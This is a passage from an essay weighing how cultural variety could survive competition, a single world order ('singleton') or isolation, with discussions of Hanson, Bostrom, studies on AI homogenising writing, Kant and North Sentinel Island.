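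But a civilization that loves music could expand as fast as any other and start composing once the race was over. If carrying the instructions for composing slowed its ships by one part in a billion, they would arrive only ten years late on a journey of ten billion years. The race would end because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Competition might then make the frontier uniform but leave settled regions free to differ, as long as the people there could defend them and still wanted to compose.

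### Hanson on a single world culture

Hanson thinks that humanity has already lost most of its cultural variety. In *Our Big Oops* he says that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. Nations absorbed them into a few hundred, and then a single elite culture came to dominate the world. His reasoning, which *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* also sets out, is roughly as follows:

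1. Cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them and the badly adapted ones fail.
2. There are now very few independent cultures, and wealth, health and peace keep them from failing.
3. Meanwhile, activists keep changing deep norms for reasons unrelated to survival.
4. So the norms that individuals can't easily change for themselves are probably drifting in harmful directions.

Falling birth rates are his main example. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to replace the present culture in a few centuries. At that rate, the Amish would grow from about 400,000 now to about 6.5 billion in 280 years.

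Hanson gives no source for the number of peasant cultures, and neighbouring villages may have differed too little to count separately. The forecast also depends on the Amish keeping their large families and their separateness when they are no longer a small minority. The Amish are one of Hanson's best examples of a distinct culture, but they now flourish partly because a much larger and more powerful society protects them. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school beyond the eighth grade.

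Hanson also wants variety because it lets selection discard failures, a reason few conservationists would share. Someone who values each way of life for its own sake would try to rescue the cultures that Hanson expects selection to remove. He thinks dividing the world into many insular groups would help, but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation.

AI may already be making people's work more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, and gave half of them an AI that suggested the next words (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2025). The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar, mostly because the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments, including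 one in which people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan (*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, 2025). Only 6 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people who worked without it, and nine users gave their toy the same name. These studies show that sharing an AI can make people's work more alike without anyone intending it. But the tasks were short, the models are now old, and everyone with AI help in a given experiment used the same system, so we can learn almost nothing from them about what would happen over centuries, or among societies that each built their own AI.

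### Many powers or one?

Bostrom considers two ways to keep competition from eliminating the lives he values. A society could prevent harmful variants from ever arising, but he thinks this might require banning experiment and self-improvement, which would leave the world stagnant. It could instead change which variants succeed, for example by taxing minds that outsource everything and subsidizing those that don't.

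A single state that did this would fall behind rivals that didn't, so selection would resume among states. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, an alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. It need not impose one way of life and could leave most people alone.

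To protect variety, a singleton could act like a park service for civilizations, with laws against conquest and few others. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He warned in the earlier paper that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

A power strong enough to protect a hundred cultures could also suppress them all, and the conduct of existing governments gives reason to worry that it would. *The Great Smoothing Out*, a forum essay on disappearing traditions, describes a new Chinese law that gives Mandarin priority over minority languages in schools. It also cites a report that the authorities have censored or banned more than 80 per cent of Mongolian-language websites in China.

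Distance would make a singleton harder to run. An essay in Nautilus asks what use the police would be if they took three weeks to respond to a robbery. A cosmic government might take centuries to respond. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that independent colonies could undo a world government's achievements if their values drifted or they outcompeted industries at home. Even one group that escaped and kept expanding could do this. He therefore expects governments to be tempted to ban colonies beyond some manageable limit, which would also prevent most of the variety that space could hold.

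Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. If 10,000 colonies each had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking away in any century, we should expect about one breakaway every thousand years. If better checks halved the risk each century, the expected number over all future time would be only 0.2. But if the number of colonies also doubled each century, we should still expect one every thousand years. The plan would also make everyone alike in one deep respect, though a desire to obey a few laws against conquest would still let people differ in many other ways.

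Leaving civilizations independent also risks losing variety. They might fight until few remained, or become alike because each had to match its rivals' weapons and factories. They could also merge peacefully. A commenter on the forum post *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* suggests that when two powerful AIs meet, they may pool their resources and pursue an average of their aims. That would avoid a war but could leave one kind of civilization where there had been two. The commenter also suggests a possibility that would preserve more variety, in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so each side keeps the stars it reaches first.

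Immanuel Kant saw attractions in both a world state and separate states. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* opens with a passage from Kant's 1795 essay, which says that states should give up their lawless freedom and form an international state that would grow to include all peoples. But in the same essay, Kant expected nations to refuse and settled for a league. He also warned that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, and thought that differences of language and religion helped to prevent one.

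Valuing variety isn't enough to decide between independent civilizations and a singleton. Suppose there are 100 kinds of civilization. If they stay independent, there is an even chance that all 100 will survive or that only five will. A singleton would keep all 100 unless it became oppressive and left only one. By the logarithmic formula used earlier, the singleton is better for variety if its chance of becoming oppressive is below about 33 per cent. If we simply count kinds, it is better up to 48 per cent. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to use these thresholds, and two people who value variety equally could reasonably disagree about the chances.

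They might also disagree about which differences matter, because political independence doesn't guarantee different ways of life. Ten thousand sovereign civilizations could all have become the same sort of efficient, joyless economy, and a single government could rule over people who live in very different ways.

### North Sentinel Island

Heyd doubts that a protected enclave preserves diversity at all. He says zoos, gene banks and artificial tribal reservations satisfy our curiosity while showing that actual diversity has declined. In his view, people who preserve a way of life for the record have accepted that it is no longer alive.

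India's policy towards North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a good test of this. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there, and outsiders don't understand their language. In 1880 a British officer kidnapped six islanders. Two soon died, and he sent the other four, all children, back with presents. Other Andaman peoples suffered far more from contact, and disease reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand to a few dozen. Indian officials began bringing gifts to North Sentinel in 1967 but stopped these visits in the 1990s. India now forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The islanders often shoot arrows at people who approach, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary.

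Heyd's description doesn't fit this case well. Nobody moved the islanders there or put them on display, and outsiders learn very little from them. They raise their own children and keep changing. After a cargo ship ran aground on the reef in 1981, for example, they made weapons and tools from its iron. Heyd is right that an exclusion zone is a sign of decline, since India would hardly need one if the neighbouring peoples had fared better, but decline elsewhere doesn't mean that the culture inside the zone is dead.

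The policy works partly because India is so much stronger than anyone likely to trespass. Unlike the kākāpō, the islanders fight back, but India asks nothing of them, so there is little to fight about. The islanders could easily die of diseases to which they have no immunity, and they have made it plain that they want visitors to leave. Those are sufficient reasons to stay away, whether or not India values variety.

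Variety would become a separate reason to keep the islanders isolated only if they changed their minds about isolation. If some of them paddled out to a patrol boat and asked for medicine and schools, someone who cared only about keeping cultures different would have a reason to turn them back. Doing so would make the island the kind of reservation Heyd criticizes, whose inhabitants serve other people's purposes.

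*The Great Smoothing Out* describes a gentler version of the problem. Yuri is the granddaughter of a shrine maiden in a small Japanese town. Her only sister doesn't want to learn the shrine's traditions, so they will die out unless Yuri continues them. One commenter says that forcing people to keep a tradition alive is tyranny. Another replies that a tradition needs a certain number of followers, so it can disappear even if many people would have been glad to keep it going together. Both points seem right, and they are reasons to pay for classes and help willing people find each other rather than make anyone stay.

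The freedom to leave does little for people who don't know what else exists. A child on North Sentinel has never heard of vaccines and so can't ask for one. India has no safe way to tell the islanders what they are missing, because visitors could infect them with deadly diseases. A radio message to another star carries no germs, so a power that sheltered a distant civilization would need a different justification for keeping its members ignorant.
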